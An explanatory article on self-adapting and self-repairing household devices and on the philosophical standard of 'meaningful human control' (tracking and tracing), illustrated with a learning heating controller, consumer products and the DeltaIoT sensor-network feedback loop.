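# Can humans keep meaningful control over everyday devices that adapt and repair themselves?

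## What are self-adapting and self-repairing devices, and which exist today?

A self-adapting device is an everyday object with software that changes its own settings, behaviour or code as conditions change, without a person ordering each change. A self-repairing device detects and corrects its own faults without a person's help. These devices range from heating controllers and loudspeakers to cars, household robots and medical implants. They save their owners work but also take over choices that owners used to make. Engineers, philosophers and lawyers disagree about how much control anyone keeps over these devices. Many of them use the standard of meaningful human control, which requires that a system respond to human reasons and that some person can fairly bear responsibility for what it does.

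A home heating controller can serve as a running example. A plain thermostat holds the temperature someone sets. A learning controller, which shops have sold for more than a decade, also records when people turn the dial and when the house is empty, and it computes a timetable from that record. After a few weeks, it warms the bathroom before the first alarm goes off and lets the living room cool at eleven. Nobody in the house wrote that timetable, and it changes when the family's hours do.

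### Two principles and three positions for a person

Engineers have a fairly settled definition of self-adaptation. In *State of the Art on Self-adaptive Systems*, Mahdavi Hezavehi (2025) defines it by two principles from the computer scientist Danny Weyns. The external principle is that the system keeps meeting its goals despite change and uncertainty, with little or no human intervention. The internal principle is that the system has two distinct parts, a managed system and a managing system. The managed system does the job people bought the device for. The managing system is a feedback loop that monitors the managed system and its surroundings and changes the managed system when needed, usually following the MAPE-K cycle (monitor, analyse, plan, execute, with shared knowledge). In the heating controller, the managed system reads the thermometer and switches the boiler, while the managing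 system rewrites the timetable.

The internal principle mostly determines which devices count as self-adapting. A plain thermostat falls outside the definition because nothing inside it alters the rule by which it switches, so it has no managing system. It looks slightly adaptive from the outside only because it keeps the room at 20 degrees when the weather changes, without anyone's help. The principle also shows that people keep a role however clever the device becomes, because a managing system takes its adaptation goals as an input. Somebody decided that the heating controller should save gas, and how much discomfort to accept for each cubic metre saved. In a consumer product, that person usually works for the maker.

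Self-repair, which engineers call "self-healing", works the same way, but the trigger is a fault. If the bedroom sensor reports 45 degrees in January, the controller's software might restart the sensor, ignore it and rely on the one in the hall, or restore the last version of the program that worked. Engineers count all of these as repairs, even though relying on the hall sensor leaves the bedroom sensor broken. Each requires a stored description of healthy operation, called the reference state, which the software uses to detect a fault.

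How involved a person is depends on whether they are in, on or out of the loop. With a person in the loop, the controller proposes a cooler night setting and waits for approval. With a person on the loop, it makes the change, shows it on a phone and lets the owner undo it. A person out of the loop neither approves nor watches. Mahdavi Hezavehi defines the first two positions slightly differently, in that an operator in the loop may carry out any part of the managing system's work, not just the approval, but the practical distinction is still whether the change waits for a human.

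### From the data centre to the home

In 2001 IBM launched autonomic computing, a programme for large computer installations that gave the field its vocabulary. It was named after the autonomic nervous system, which regulates heartbeat and breathing without conscious effort. IBM worried that increasingly complex networks were outgrowing the supply of people able to run them, and one estimate at the time was that labour could cost up to 18 times as much as equipment. IBM's plan was that administrators would set general policies and the machines would configure, heal, optimise and protect themselves. Mahdavi Hezavehi credits Oreizy and colleagues with a pioneering model of adaptation in 1998, before IBM's programme, and cites a large 2023 survey as evidence that industry now applies the principles widely.

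One of IBM's eight conditions for an autonomic system is that it should anticipate demand while keeping its workings hidden from its users. This is reasonable in a data centre, where trained staff write the policies and read the logs, but it seems odd for kitchen appliances because households have no such staff.

A few years later, German researchers extended the idea beyond the data centre under the name organic computing. They expected people soon to live among large collections of devices that sense their surroundings, communicate freely and organise themselves, and the German Research Foundation funded a priority programme on how to build them. The researchers added other properties to IBM's four, including that a system should explain itself. As early as 2004, Christian Müller-Schloer, one of the founders, asked in the title of a paper whether "controlled emergence" was feasible, meaning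 whether designers can keep within bounds behaviour that they never programmed into any single part.

The European Commission set up an expert group on the Internet of Things (the network of connected physical objects) in 2010 and published its report in February 2013. According to Meier-Hahn (2013), in *European Commission publishes report on internet of things*, the ethics subgroup warned that people are not used to objects acting on their own, especially in unexpected ways, and that questions of responsibility and liability would grow more pressing as unintended effects became more common. The governance subgroup argued for a year and a half over whether the subject was new, and decided against a separate forum for it. The Commission also consulted the public, and EPoSS's *Conclusions of the Internet of Things public consultation* reports 600 responses from individuals and organisations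 between April and July 2012.

The most lasting product of the group was a list of ethical concerns by one of its members, Jeroen van den Hoven, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology. Ebersold and Glass (2016), in *The Internet of Things*, reproduce eleven items, three of which bear directly on control:

- **Distributed control.** No central point governs a network with so many nodes, which makes it hard to say where accountability lies.
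- **Unpredictability.** The network grows piece by piece, and behaviour emerges from it that users lack the knowledge to foresee.
- **Autonomous agency.** Connected surroundings may intervene in human affairs in ways that no person directly caused or expected.

In a parallel list from the Commission's own research centre, *Agency in the Internet of Things*, Guimarães Pereira, Benessia and Curvelo (2013) extend one of these points to the developer, who, like the user, may lack full or even relevant knowledge of the environment. A family that doesn't know why its house went cold can ring the maker, but if the cause lay in how the maker's controller interacted with another firm's window sensor and a third firm's electricity tariff, the maker may not know either, and the family has nobody else to ring. The researchers admit that they had no deployed systems to study and worked largely from analogy,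 so their list, like van den Hoven's, is a set of forecasts.

People already disagreed about what to do about it. Ebersold and Glass argue that the Internet of Things cannot function if users must explicitly permit every action, so control has to move from the user to the devices. It is hard to deny that requiring permission for everything is impractical, since nobody wants to approve each firing of the boiler. But control need not move to the devices, because an owner on the loop can see and reverse a change without having approved it in advance. In *Digressions on Ethics in the Internet of Things*, Gérald Santucci reports that van den Hoven himself advised a "social contract" under which people delegate actions to objects and the objects carry out only what people actually intended. Santucci, who ran the Commission's Internet of Things unit from 2005 to 2012, treats the risk of losing full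 control as a reason for ethical guidelines like those for artificial intelligence.

### Five degrees of change

Devices differ in how much of themselves they can change. The levels below range from a device that changes nothing about itself to one that changes its own hardware.

| Degree | What changes | Example | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed feedback | Only the output | Plain thermostat | On sale for generations |
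| Learned settings | Values inside a program that stays the same | Learning heating controller | On sale |
| Software replaced from outside | The program, by the maker's decision | Voice assistant that moves to a language model | On sale, in very large numbers |
| Software the device rewrites itself | The program, by the device's own operation | Controller that writes and installs a new control routine | Research prototypes; household robots on trial come partway |
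| A body the device rebuilds | The hardware | Robot that adds or swaps its own modules | Laboratories only |

Strictly speaking, replaced software is not self-adaptation, since the maker's engineers write the change and the device only installs it. It is on the ladder because the owner sees a familiar device suddenly behave differently, although nobody in the house asked for the change. The ladder does not rank devices by danger. Car brakes that use fixed feedback can kill someone, unlike a loudspeaker that relearns the acoustics of a room.

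It also doesn't measure initiative, which Lee (2026), in *Proactive Computing*, uses to sort the same devices. A reactive system waits for a request. A context-aware one adjusts to the present situation, often by fixed rules, and a predictive one estimates what comes next. A proactive system acts on the estimate before anyone asks, and Lee considers the hard step to be deciding whether to act on a predicted need. A heating controller that calculates that the family will be home at six is predictive; if it turns on the boiler at five, it is proactive. A device can take initiative without changing itself, as an old mechanical timer does when it starts the heating every morning. It can also change itself without taking initiative, like the self-tuning loudspeaker, which constantly adjusts its own settings but starts nothing. The learning controller does both, so its owner can be surprised by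 what it does and by how that differs from what it did last month.

Upkeep is probably a bigger reason than technical ability that makers replace a device's software instead of letting the device rewrite it. Language models can already write working code, but a maker that let each unit rewrite its own software would soon have to support a different program on each one and take responsibility for them all.

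### What people own in late 2026

Lee cites an estimate by the research firm IoT Analytics of 21.1 billion connected devices in 2025, up from 18.5 billion a year earlier. This estimate doesn't show how many devices are self-adapting, since many connected devices may not be. Santucci also warns that such counts vary with the definition used. Ebersold and Glass quoted a forecast by another firm, IDC, of 28.1 billion by 2020. Either growth fell far short of that forecast, the two firms counted different things, or both.

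Amazon began testing Alexa+, a version of its home voice assistant that runs on large language models, in February 2025 and opened it to all US Prime members a year later (MacRumors, *Amazon's Alexa+ Now Free for All U.S. Prime Members*, 2026). It controls household devices and books rides and repairs. Most of the hardware was already in people's homes, so Amazon could upgrade it by replacing only the software. In January 2026, the Amazon executive in charge of Alexa said that the company had sold more than 600 million devices and that 97% of all those it had ever shipped could run the new assistant (Storyboard18, *97% Amazon devices compatible with Alexa+ as company pushes AI assistant adoption*, 2026).

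Amazon upgraded some Prime members to Alexa+ automatically, without waiting for their consent. Some objected because they preferred the old assistant, and the company then let them go back by voice command, according to the Greek news site Newsbeast's *Amazon Alexa+*. Engineers call this return to an earlier version a rollback. Owners could use it only after the change, and only because Amazon chose to offer it.

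It is not entirely clear how many people use the new assistant. Amazon (2026) reported "hundreds of millions" of customers in October, up from the tens of millions it reported at the start of the year. In the October announcement, it also introduced a small loudspeaker with a built-in hub for lights, locks and thermostats, and a larger one that continuously tunes its sound to the room. Part of the increase in customers may reflect a name change. In May, Amazon gave the Alexa name to the shopping assistant on its website, and Modern Retail's *Amazon says more than 400M customers have used Alexa for Shopping* (2026) reports that more than 400 million customers had used that assistant within twelve months. If the October figure includes them, it is a poor measure of how many households let a language model run their heating.

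Suppliers sold almost 34.2 million consumer robots in 2025, 37% more than the year before, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). This total counts only 238 suppliers, so the true number is probably higher. Most of these robots are domestic machines, such as vacuum cleaners that map the rooms they clean, and belong with the devices that learn their settings. Suppliers sold only about 7,000 full-size humanoid robots, for commercial and professional use, and many of these still need a person to steer them remotely.

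Humanoid robots for the home are close to reaching the market. The American company 1X (2026) began full-scale production of its NEO robot in April, after selling more than 10,000 in advance within five days. The first units went to its own laboratory and in-house home testing, and the company plans to ship to customers in 2026. Tesla has delayed deliveries of its Optimus robot to late 2027 because of problems with the robot's hands, durability and AI (Lambert, 2026).

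1X's robot NEO can change after purchase even though it does little independently. *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, from the Czech site SMARTmania, reports that NEO manages only basic chores on its own and that 1X has blocked it from cooking. In an early press trial, with a human operator steering every movement, it took two minutes to fold one garment and nearly fell while closing a dishwasher. For a task NEO has not learned, the owner books a session in which a 1X employee with a virtual-reality headset guides it through the work. The person in the loop therefore works for the maker, but the owner has to approve the connection by voice or phone, and lights on the robot's head change colour while the employee is connected. 1X also uses the robot's experience from each session to improve the AI model it runs on, which places NEO between devices whose software the maker replaces and devices that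 rewrite their own.

Tesla's Full Self-Driving is still a driver-assistance product that requires an attentive human ready to take over, according to News' *Tesla aims to begin Cybercab deliveries to customers by years-end* (2026), so the driver is on the loop. But the company's two-seat Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals, so a passenger cannot take over. In October 2026, every Cybercab in production was going to Tesla's own taxi fleet, and a small number of customer deliveries were planned by the end of the year. The US road safety regulator was investigating whether the vehicle meets federal standards. Tesla expects some customer-owned cars to join the fleet around the second quarter of 2027, and they will have to operate inside its service areas and under its fleet management system.

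## What makes human control meaningful?

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the campaign against autonomous weapons, which, once launched, select and attack targets without human intervention. According to Wood (2026), Richard Moyes of the campaign group Article 36 coined it in 2013, when he called on the British government to regulate such weapons. Campaigners feared that the weapons would fail to distinguish soldiers from civilians and that nobody would be held responsible for the deaths. Some also thought it wrong in itself to let a machine control whether a person lives. The phrase covered all these worries, and diplomats could support it without agreeing on what it meant. The United Nations expert group on these weapons has since adopted "context-appropriate human judgment and control". Wood thinks this is probably because some states found the older phrase too political,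 and he sees the new wording as a continuation of the same idea.

Human control is called "meaningful" to exclude cases where a person is present but controls very little. Someone whose whole job is to press a button when a light comes on has neither the information nor the options to do anything else. An owner who taps "OK" on every new timetable from the heating controller may be in much the same position. Other people can influence a machine but do so badly because they misjudge what it can do.

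### A theory of responsibility extended to machines

Five years after Moyes's proposal, designers and policymakers still had no detailed account of what "meaningful human control" required. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to supply one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. Van den Hoven is the Delft philosopher who drew up the list of concerns for the European Commission's expert group. The two started from the free will debate, in which philosophers have long asked what kind of control makes people responsible for what they do.

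Some philosophers in that debate believe that responsibility depends on a special human power to escape ordinary causes. On that view, handing a decision to a machine seems to remove responsibility for it, since no machine has that power. Compatibilists hold that people can be responsible even though their actions have causes. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven build on a compatibilist theory by John Fischer and Mark Ravizza (1998), who argue that a person must have "guidance control" over an action to be responsible for it. The theory sets two conditions on the mechanism that leads to the action, meaning the process by which the person decides.

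The mechanism must respond to reasons, which means it must enable the person to recognise strong reasons for or against an action, and to act on them, across a broad enough range of circumstances. Someone with agoraphobia may see a stranger in the street who needs help and accept that they ought to go out, but be unable to. They are excused because their mechanism enables them to recognise the reason but not to act on it.

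The mechanism must also be the person's own. People make it their own by believing, on proper evidence, that their decisions affect the world and that others may fairly praise or blame them for the effects. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin is still responsible for the result, because they knowingly chose a random method. A brainwashed person might respond to reasons perfectly well, but through a mechanism that somebody else installed.

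Fischer and Ravizza's theory was about a single human mind. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend it by counting machines as part of the mechanism through which people act, drawing on philosophers who argue that thinking already relies on tools outside the head. On this view, a family, its heating controller and the maker's engineers form one decision-making system, and the same two conditions apply to all of it. This step is the most open to challenge, because a controller designed by strangers is less obviously part of a family's decision-making than a habit is part of a person's. If the controller isn't part of the family's decision-making, the theory of personal responsibility gives much less support to what follows.

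### Tracking

The tracking condition requires a system under meaningful human control to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, however many layers of software and hardware lie between a person and the final effect. This responsiveness must be demonstrable and verifiable.

"Respond" has a technical sense, which comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose a viewer switches on the television during a tennis final, sees Federer win and concludes that he is the champion. He is, but the broadcaster was showing last year's final during a rain break. The viewer's belief is true and well founded, yet it isn't knowledge, because she would have held it even if Federer had lost. Nozick therefore requires that a belief would change if the facts did. For a heating controller that estimates whether anyone is at home, the test has two parts:

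- If somebody were at home, the controller would register a person.
- If nobody were at home, it would not register one.

Tracking applies the same test to reasons. If the family had different reasons for heating the house, the controller would heat it differently.

The test concerns what a device would do in other circumstances, so a good record is not enough to pass it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that seemed to separate wolves from huskies without error but was detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf photographs. A heating controller could make a similar mistake by learning that no movement in the hall means the house is empty. It would be right all autumn, until someone spent a day ill in bed and the house went cold. "Demonstrably and verifiably" means that somebody has to be able to find such errors. The theory doesn't require perfection,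 and what counts as good enough depends on the purpose.

Kozlovski (2025) points out in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* that writers in this field use "moral reasons" broadly, as a placeholder for plans, goals, preferences, values and norms, so the wish for a warm bathroom at seven counts. The controller only has to behave as the relevant reasons require, and it doesn't need to understand morality to do so.

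Under this definition, the relevant reasons must be human, but they may belong to designers or legislators instead of the person using the device. Meaningful control can therefore serve bad ends. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the case of a commander who carries out an unlawful attack with a weapon she knows cannot obey the laws of war. The weapon tracks her reasons, and she is plainly guilty. In a rented flat, a heating controller that keeps the tenants cold to save the landlord money could likewise be under the landlord's meaningful control.

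Whether a device tracks reasons also depends on what people know about it. A crew can use a cockpit gauge that always shows 10% too much fuel if they know about the error, but the gauge is dangerous for a new crew who don't. A family that moves into a house with a controller trained on the previous owners is like the new crew, because they don't know how the
controller's behavior differs from what they would expect.

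Designers can improve tracking by changing a device's surroundings, without making the device cleverer. If a self-driving car can't deal safely with cyclists, planners can give the car a separate lane. If a heating controller can't recognise a sleeping baby, the parents can fit the nursery radiator with a plain valve that the controller can't move.

### Tracing

Ownership of the mechanism becomes the tracing condition. At least one person involved in designing, programming, operating or deploying the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects.

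The name "tracing" comes from cases like drunk driving. A driver too drunk to control a car is still responsible for the crash, because responsibility traces back to the earlier choice to drink. If someone had secretly drugged the driver's tea, responsibility would trace back to that person. With machines, it can trace back to many people. A pilot should check before take-off that the aircraft will let them do their duty in an emergency, but has to rely on the engineers, inspectors and mechanics who worked on it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that designers have a duty to make such checks possible for users.

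The two Boeing Max crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, show the harm that a loss of meaningful control can cause. Calvert, Johnsen and George (2024) report in *Designing automated vehicle and traffic systems towards meaningful human control* that faulty sensors gave false readings to a new automatic control system that the pilots did not know was on board. The sensor fault was a failure of tracking, since the system responded to a state of the aircraft that did not exist. Because the pilots did not know about the system, responsibility could not fairly be traced to them, although it might still be traced to people at the maker.

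The same person has to meet both requirements. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commanders' business, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Each group meets only one of the two requirements for tracing. The same split could arise between a maker's engineers, who know how a heating controller learns, and an owner who feels responsible for a frail parent upstairs but doesn't know that the controller learns.

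The words "in a position to understand" are a weak point. On a generous reading, a maker passes the test if some engineer could have worked out what the device would do, even if none did. Kozlovski notes that the theory is deliberately vague about how much understanding is enough, so that it can fit different devices. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want tracing to ensure that people along the chain are able and motivated to prevent harm, not merely to identify someone to blame afterwards. An engineer who never tried to work out what the device would do doesn't serve that purpose.

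### From conditions to design rules

Neither condition tells an engineer what to build, and several researchers have tried to close that gap.

Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio started from the problem that reasons can conflict. They ranked reasons by how closely they bear on an action. A proximal reason is an immediate intention, such as wanting to brake now. A distal reason is a longer-term plan, value or social norm, such as wanting everyone to arrive alive. Kozlovski reports that they proposed a simple rule for cars. Under this rule, a car responds to a proximal reason only if it doesn't conflict with a more distal one, and if several reasons pass this test, the car responds to the most proximal. In their example, a driver called Lucy asks to steer her automated car, and the car lets her. When she fails to slow down for an obstruction, her wish to drive conflicts with the distal reason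 of safety, so the car takes back control.

The rule looks sensible on the road but less so at home. Someone who comes in from the snow and turns the dial up to 24 degrees is acting on a proximal reason. Their own plan to halve the gas bill is distal, and so is the maker's aim of cutting energy use. Applied literally, the rule would make the controller ignore the dial. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio leave open which reasons a particular system should track, and say that reasonable people may disagree. But that choice largely determines the outcome, because once a designer lists the maker's aims among the distal reasons, the rule always ranks them above what the person at the dial wants.

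Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful human control*, translate tracking and tracing into four properties that a team can design for. One is an explicit "moral operational design domain", which sets boundaries on what the system ought to do as well as what it can do. For a heating controller, these boundaries might include never letting an occupied bedroom fall below 16 degrees. Another is that the people and the software should have compatible representations of the task and of each other's limits. If the owner selects "away" for an evening out and the software treats it as a week's absence, the owner will come home to a cold house.

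Another property concerns fairness to the person in charge. Nobody should carry more responsibility than they have authority, or have more authority than ability:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

An owner may have full authority to override the timetable but lack the ability, because the first sign of a change is the gas bill two months later. Under this rule, it would be wrong to hold the owner responsible for the bill. The last property is a set of explicit links between what the software does and the decisions of people who know they are responsible for it, with those decisions logged so others can inspect them. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that this may demand more than the original tracing condition, which required a suitable person but no record.

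They developed these properties through structured brainstorming across several disciplines, and illustrated them with two scenarios, an automated car and a hiring tool. They admit that moral boundaries will stay blurred, because people disagree about them and many of the values involved are hard to measure. The properties are best read as a good checklist that still needs trials.

Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, went further towards a general method. He reviewed work on weapons, automated driving and healthcare, compared five related concepts and derived nine principles. Tracking and tracing are two of them. The others require designers to:

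- distinguish people close to the operation from distant ones such as regulators;
- treat the device, its users and its surroundings as one system;
- apply the idea to evaluation as well as design;
- provide for updating;
- involve a broad range of stakeholders;
- make clear how people and machines share control;
- build in redundancy, so that one failure doesn't end control.

Calvert notes that redundancy was missing from the earlier theory.

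The principle on updating matters most for devices that change. Calvert distinguishes two kinds of updating. In distal updating, designers or regulators deliberately change the device or the person's role, for example through a software release. In proximal updating, the device or its user learns from experience, as when a controller relearns its timetable. He treats both as ways to improve control, and assumes that an AI-driven car that learns will come to follow human reasons better. This is optimistic, because a controller can also learn from a fortnight when the family was away, or from a child playing with the buttons.

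### A score for tracing

Calvert also describes a cascade model, developed for automated driving, that gives a system a numerical score for tracing. To produce the score, an assessor identifies the people involved with the system and evaluates how far each can exert meaningful control. The example below applies that idea to the heating controller, but its scale, figures and formula are invented for illustration, so the result is not a score by the published method.

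Each person gets a mark from 0 to 1 for ability to act, for understanding of the device and for acceptance of responsibility. A person's score is the lowest of their three marks, because tracing needs all three in one person. The device's score is the highest score that any person reaches, because one suitable person is enough. In symbols:

score = max over all people of min(ability, understanding, responsibility)

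| Person | Ability to act | Understanding | Acceptance of responsibility | Person's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Maker's software engineer | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Help-desk worker | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The controller scores 0.4. If the assessor had taken the best mark in each column, regardless of whose it was, the lowest would have been 0.8. The difference reflects the split between programmers and commanders. The household and the maker together have plenty of ability, understanding and conscientiousness, but no one person has enough of all three.

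Assessors can also use the calculation to decide where to focus improvements. Better explanations that raised the owner's understanding to 0.6 would raise the score to 0.6. If the maker instead made the engineer answerable for cold houses, and the engineer's acceptance of responsibility rose to 0.8, the score would reach 0.7. More help desk staff would not change the score. The score depends on judgements, and two assessors could easily disagree about how well an owner understands a device. The score also leaves out tracking, which Calvert finds harder to capture in his framework.

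### The smart home

Most work on meaningful human control concerns weapons and cars, but *Meaningful Human Control over Smart Home Systems* (Umbrello, 2020) applies the idea to household devices. It opens with the case of an Alabama man who bought an internet-connected Ring camera in 2019 and later learned that a stranger had spoken through it to comment on his children as they played basketball. He sued, complaining that Ring had not required stronger protection against intruders. In the theory's terms, the camera responded very well to human reasons, but to the intruder's rather than the owner's.

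Umbrello argues that giving orders to a device is not enough for meaningful control over it. People who speak to a home assistant, or run it from a phone, may have no idea why it does what it does, in which case tracing fails for them. Tracing may still hold for a designer or even a help-desk worker who understands the device and accepts responsibility for it. He also divides household reasons into proximal ones, such as wanting the room warmer now, and distal ones, such as saving energy and obeying privacy law. A device that served only immediate wishes could defeat the purpose its owner bought it for. He says that even if nobody could intervene, a fully autonomous home assistant could remain under meaningful control if it tracked people's reasons precisely and transparently enough.

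To achieve this, he recommends value sensitive design, in which designers identify the people a product affects, find out what they value and turn those values into technical requirements. For smart homes, he stresses accessibility and the ability to explain a device's behaviour. The proposal is attractive because it involves household members early, when the design is still easy to change.

However, Umbrello's study is conceptual, and its central claims remain untested. It doesn't establish that people can state their long-term reasons in a form engineers can use, or that an on-screen explanation helps an owner understand the device. It also doesn't show how well values collected before a product goes on sale still describe a household after five years of births, illnesses and new jobs. His claim that an assistant could need no override most needs evidence, because people rely on an override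 when tracking turns out to be worse than the maker believed.

### Objections to the theory

One complaint about the phrase "meaningful human control" is that it means too many things. "Meaningful" may describe the human, which would rule out a toddler adjusting the thermostat. It may describe the control, which would rule out approving something without thinking. Or it may refer to the things that matter in life, which people might want to keep for themselves however good the machine is. "Human" could mean the owner, the designer, a guest or the government, and what they control could be the device's output, the data it learns from or the decision to use it at all. A maker could advertise "human control" while satisfying only one of these readings.

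Tracking and tracing partly address the complaint by replacing the slogan with conditions that someone can check. They give little guidance on which humans should have control, and none on whether some choices should stay with people regardless. Anyone who claims that a device is under meaningful human control should therefore have to specify who controls it and what they control.

Kozlovski raises a deeper objection. Tracking depends on a system being able to weigh the relevant reasons and find out which option they favour, but often they don't favour any. He borrows the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of someone choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Neither may be better, but it would be odd to call them exactly equal and toss a coin. More information wouldn't help, because there is no common unit for measuring the two lives. Households often make smaller choices of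 this kind, such as between a warmer house in the evening, a lower bill and lower emissions. All are worth having, and no fact determines how many euros an hour of comfort is worth.

The existing design rules don't solve this. Boundaries remove unacceptable options but leave several acceptable ones. The proximity scale can settle a conflict by ranking the reasons, but if it does so by giving each a precise value, it relies on a unit of measurement that may not exist. The problem also weakens tracing. Kozlovski imagines a meal planner that recommends a banana over a pear because bananas are creamy, which doesn't explain why creaminess should outweigh the pear's sweetness. This matters little with fruit, but a doctor who had to justify giving an organ to one patient instead of another would need a better explanation.

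He discusses two possible remedies and leaves their development to later work. Designers could pick one precise definition of the goal, arbitrarily if necessary, and let the software apply it. Or, following the philosopher Ruth Chang, a person could commit to one of the options and so create a new reason to favour it. The second seems clearly better for household devices. If a family decides to put comfort first this winter, the controller can track a goal the family chose. If the software instead uses a weight that an engineer chose or an algorithm learned, the family may never discover that there was a choice. Some theorists would have the software make no recommendation in such cases. Kozlovski warns that this could make the software nearly useless if the cases are common, but a controller could ask the family once a season rather than every evening.

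So the objection probably doesn't defeat tracking, but it does limit what tracking can achieve. A device can avoid everything the reasons rule out, and then it needs a person to choose among the remaining options.

Wood makes the opposite objection, that tracking demands too much. He imagines an office thermostat that senses how warm its owner feels and uses machine learning to improve its estimates. One day it cools the room because the owner is wearing a thick sweater, even though a colleague whose medical condition makes cold dangerous is due for a meeting. The thermostat fails to track a serious moral reason, yet Wood thinks the owner still has control over it and exercised that control negligently by forgetting about the colleague.

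Wood argues that people can control a machine through decisions they make in advance. A commander who knows that a weapon can't tell a tank from a bulldozer can keep it away from farmland, or use it at night when farmers are asleep. Nobody then watches the weapon or can recall it, but human choices have limited what it can do. For Wood, control depends on whether the machine extends a person's will. He contrasts this case with people who approve every action that software recommends but have stopped thinking for themselves. On this view, a heating controller with firm limits and no supervision could be under better control than one whose owner automatically approves its requests every night.

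This is a useful correction to the idea that more approval means more control, but it is weaker as an objection to tracking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven already accept that people can control a system from a distance, and they apply tracking to the machine together with its users and surroundings. Wood's precautions against hitting a bulldozer are a way for that larger system to track the reason not to kill farmers. The thermostat case shows that the two sides use "control" differently. For Wood it means that the outcome results from a competent person's choices, while tracking also requires that the relevant reasons affect the outcome, which a frail visitor might reasonably want.

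Wood's claim that humans keep ultimate control assumes that the machine does not learn while in use, which limits how far it applies to devices that adapt. He says that some systems that do learn in use probably should not be deployed. He is writing about weapons, and a heating controller is far less dangerous. But advance limits work because the person who sets them can foresee roughly how the device will behave, and learning makes that harder. His own thermostat seems to fall outside his claim if its machine learning continues after installation.

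### What adaptation and repair put at risk

Self-adaptation puts more strain on tracing than on tracking. It can improve or worsen tracking. For example, a controller that notices a newborn's feeding times and warms the nursery at three in the morning follows the family's reasons better than any timetable they would have written. But a person understands a device as it was when they last looked at it. Suppose that the engineer in the invented example has accepted responsibility and brought the controller's score up to 0.7. If the controller then keeps learning over a winter and the engineer's understanding of it drops from 0.8 to 0.3, the score falls to 0.3, although nobody has become less able or less conscientious. The demand for verification also becomes harder to meet, because a test result from the day of sale applies to software settings that the device has since replaced.

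Self-repair threatens tracking more than tracing. A repair returns a device to its reference state, which records what somebody considered healthy at an earlier time. If a heating controller fails in January and restores its October settings, it may heat the house as it did before the baby arrived, leaving the nursery cold at night even though every component works. Tracing can still hold if an engineer wrote the reference state, knows what it contains and accepts responsibility for it. If the controller learned its own reference state, tracing fails too, because there may be nobody who knows what the next repair will restore.

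## How does a device adapt itself, and where can a person step in?

A self-adapting device changes by repeating the MAPE-K cycle, and a person can intervene at every step by deciding what the device measures, when it reacts, what it aims for, whether a change goes ahead and what the device stores. These interventions differ in how much control they give the person and how long they make the device wait. The cycle comes from IBM's work on autonomic computing, and designers of connected devices still build on it, as in *A Domain Driven Design Based Reference Architecture for IoT Systems Engineering* (2026).

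### A network that trades lost packets for energy

The cycle is easiest to follow in DeltaIoT, a small sensor network that researchers use for experiments at KU Leuven, a Belgian university. Fifteen battery-powered nodes are spread over the computer science campus. Some read access cards at laboratory doors, and others detect movement or measure temperature. They pass their data by radio from node to node to a central gateway. A stronger radio signal loses fewer packets (small bundles of data) but drains the batteries faster. The best balance changes because interference varies with the weather and nearby Wi-Fi, and the amount of data varies with how many people are walking around.

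Weyns and Iftikhar (2019), in *ActivFORMS*, added a managing system to this network and gave it two goals. Average packet loss over 12 hours should not exceed 10%, and energy use should be as low as possible. In symbols, the software must find the configuration *c* that

minimises energy(*c*), subject to loss(*c*) < 10%

The network runs in 9.5-minute cycles. For the first eight minutes, the nodes send their data, and the software has the same eight minutes to decide on any changes. In the remaining minute and a half, the gateway sends new settings to the nodes.

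### One pass through the loop

The monitoring step records how much data each node produced, how much charge it used, what power its radio was set to and how it divided its packets among its neighbours. It also records the signal-to-noise ratio of every radio link, and the packet loss and energy use of the whole network.

During analysis, the software checks whether packet loss or energy use has risen significantly, whether interference or traffic has changed, and whether any node's settings differ from those it last applied. If any of these is true, the software searches for better settings.

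The check on settings can undo changes that a person makes by hand. Suppose a technician turns up the radio power on one node. At the next pass, the software detects a setting that it did not apply, starts an analysis and may well turn the power down again. The check does not distinguish the technician's decision from a fault. A heating controller built this way would treat someone's adjustment of a radiator valve as a disturbance to correct. To make the change last, the person would have to enter it as a goal or a limit.

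The software then lists its options. It sets each link's radio power to the level needed to keep the signal at least as strong as the noise, so it only has to choose the routes. Three nodes can each split their packets between two neighbours in steps of 20%, which gives six possible splits per node and 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 configurations in total. For each one, the software repeatedly simulates packets crossing the network to estimate packet loss and energy use. More simulation gives better estimates but takes longer. When Weyns and Iftikhar raised the accuracy for packet loss from 95% to 99%, the time to check one configuration rose from about 8 to 204 milliseconds. They also tried an older, exhaustive method, which checked only about 8 of the 216 configurations in the eight minutes available.

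Planning is simpler. The software discards every configuration with an estimated loss of 10% or more and picks the remaining one that uses the least energy. In the pass that Weyns and Iftikhar describe, the existing settings had an estimated loss of 11.3% and used 12.88 coulombs of charge. The best alternative had a loss of 9.5% and used 12.75 coulombs. The energy saving was only 1%, so the main benefit was bringing the loss back under the 10% limit. The planner then turns the chosen configuration into a list of small steps, such as setting node 7's radio to power level 5 on one link or sending 60% of its packets over another.

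In the execution step, the gateway sends these instructions to the nodes. If no configuration meets the limit, the software switches to a fixed emergency setting in which every node transmits at full power and sends every packet to all its available neighbours. Engineers often run such networks on this setting permanently to be safe. In 12-hour trials on the real network, self-adaptation used about 27% less energy than the permanent setting, saving battery life. It lost more packets, 4.9% compared with 2.6%, but the goal did not require the lower loss.

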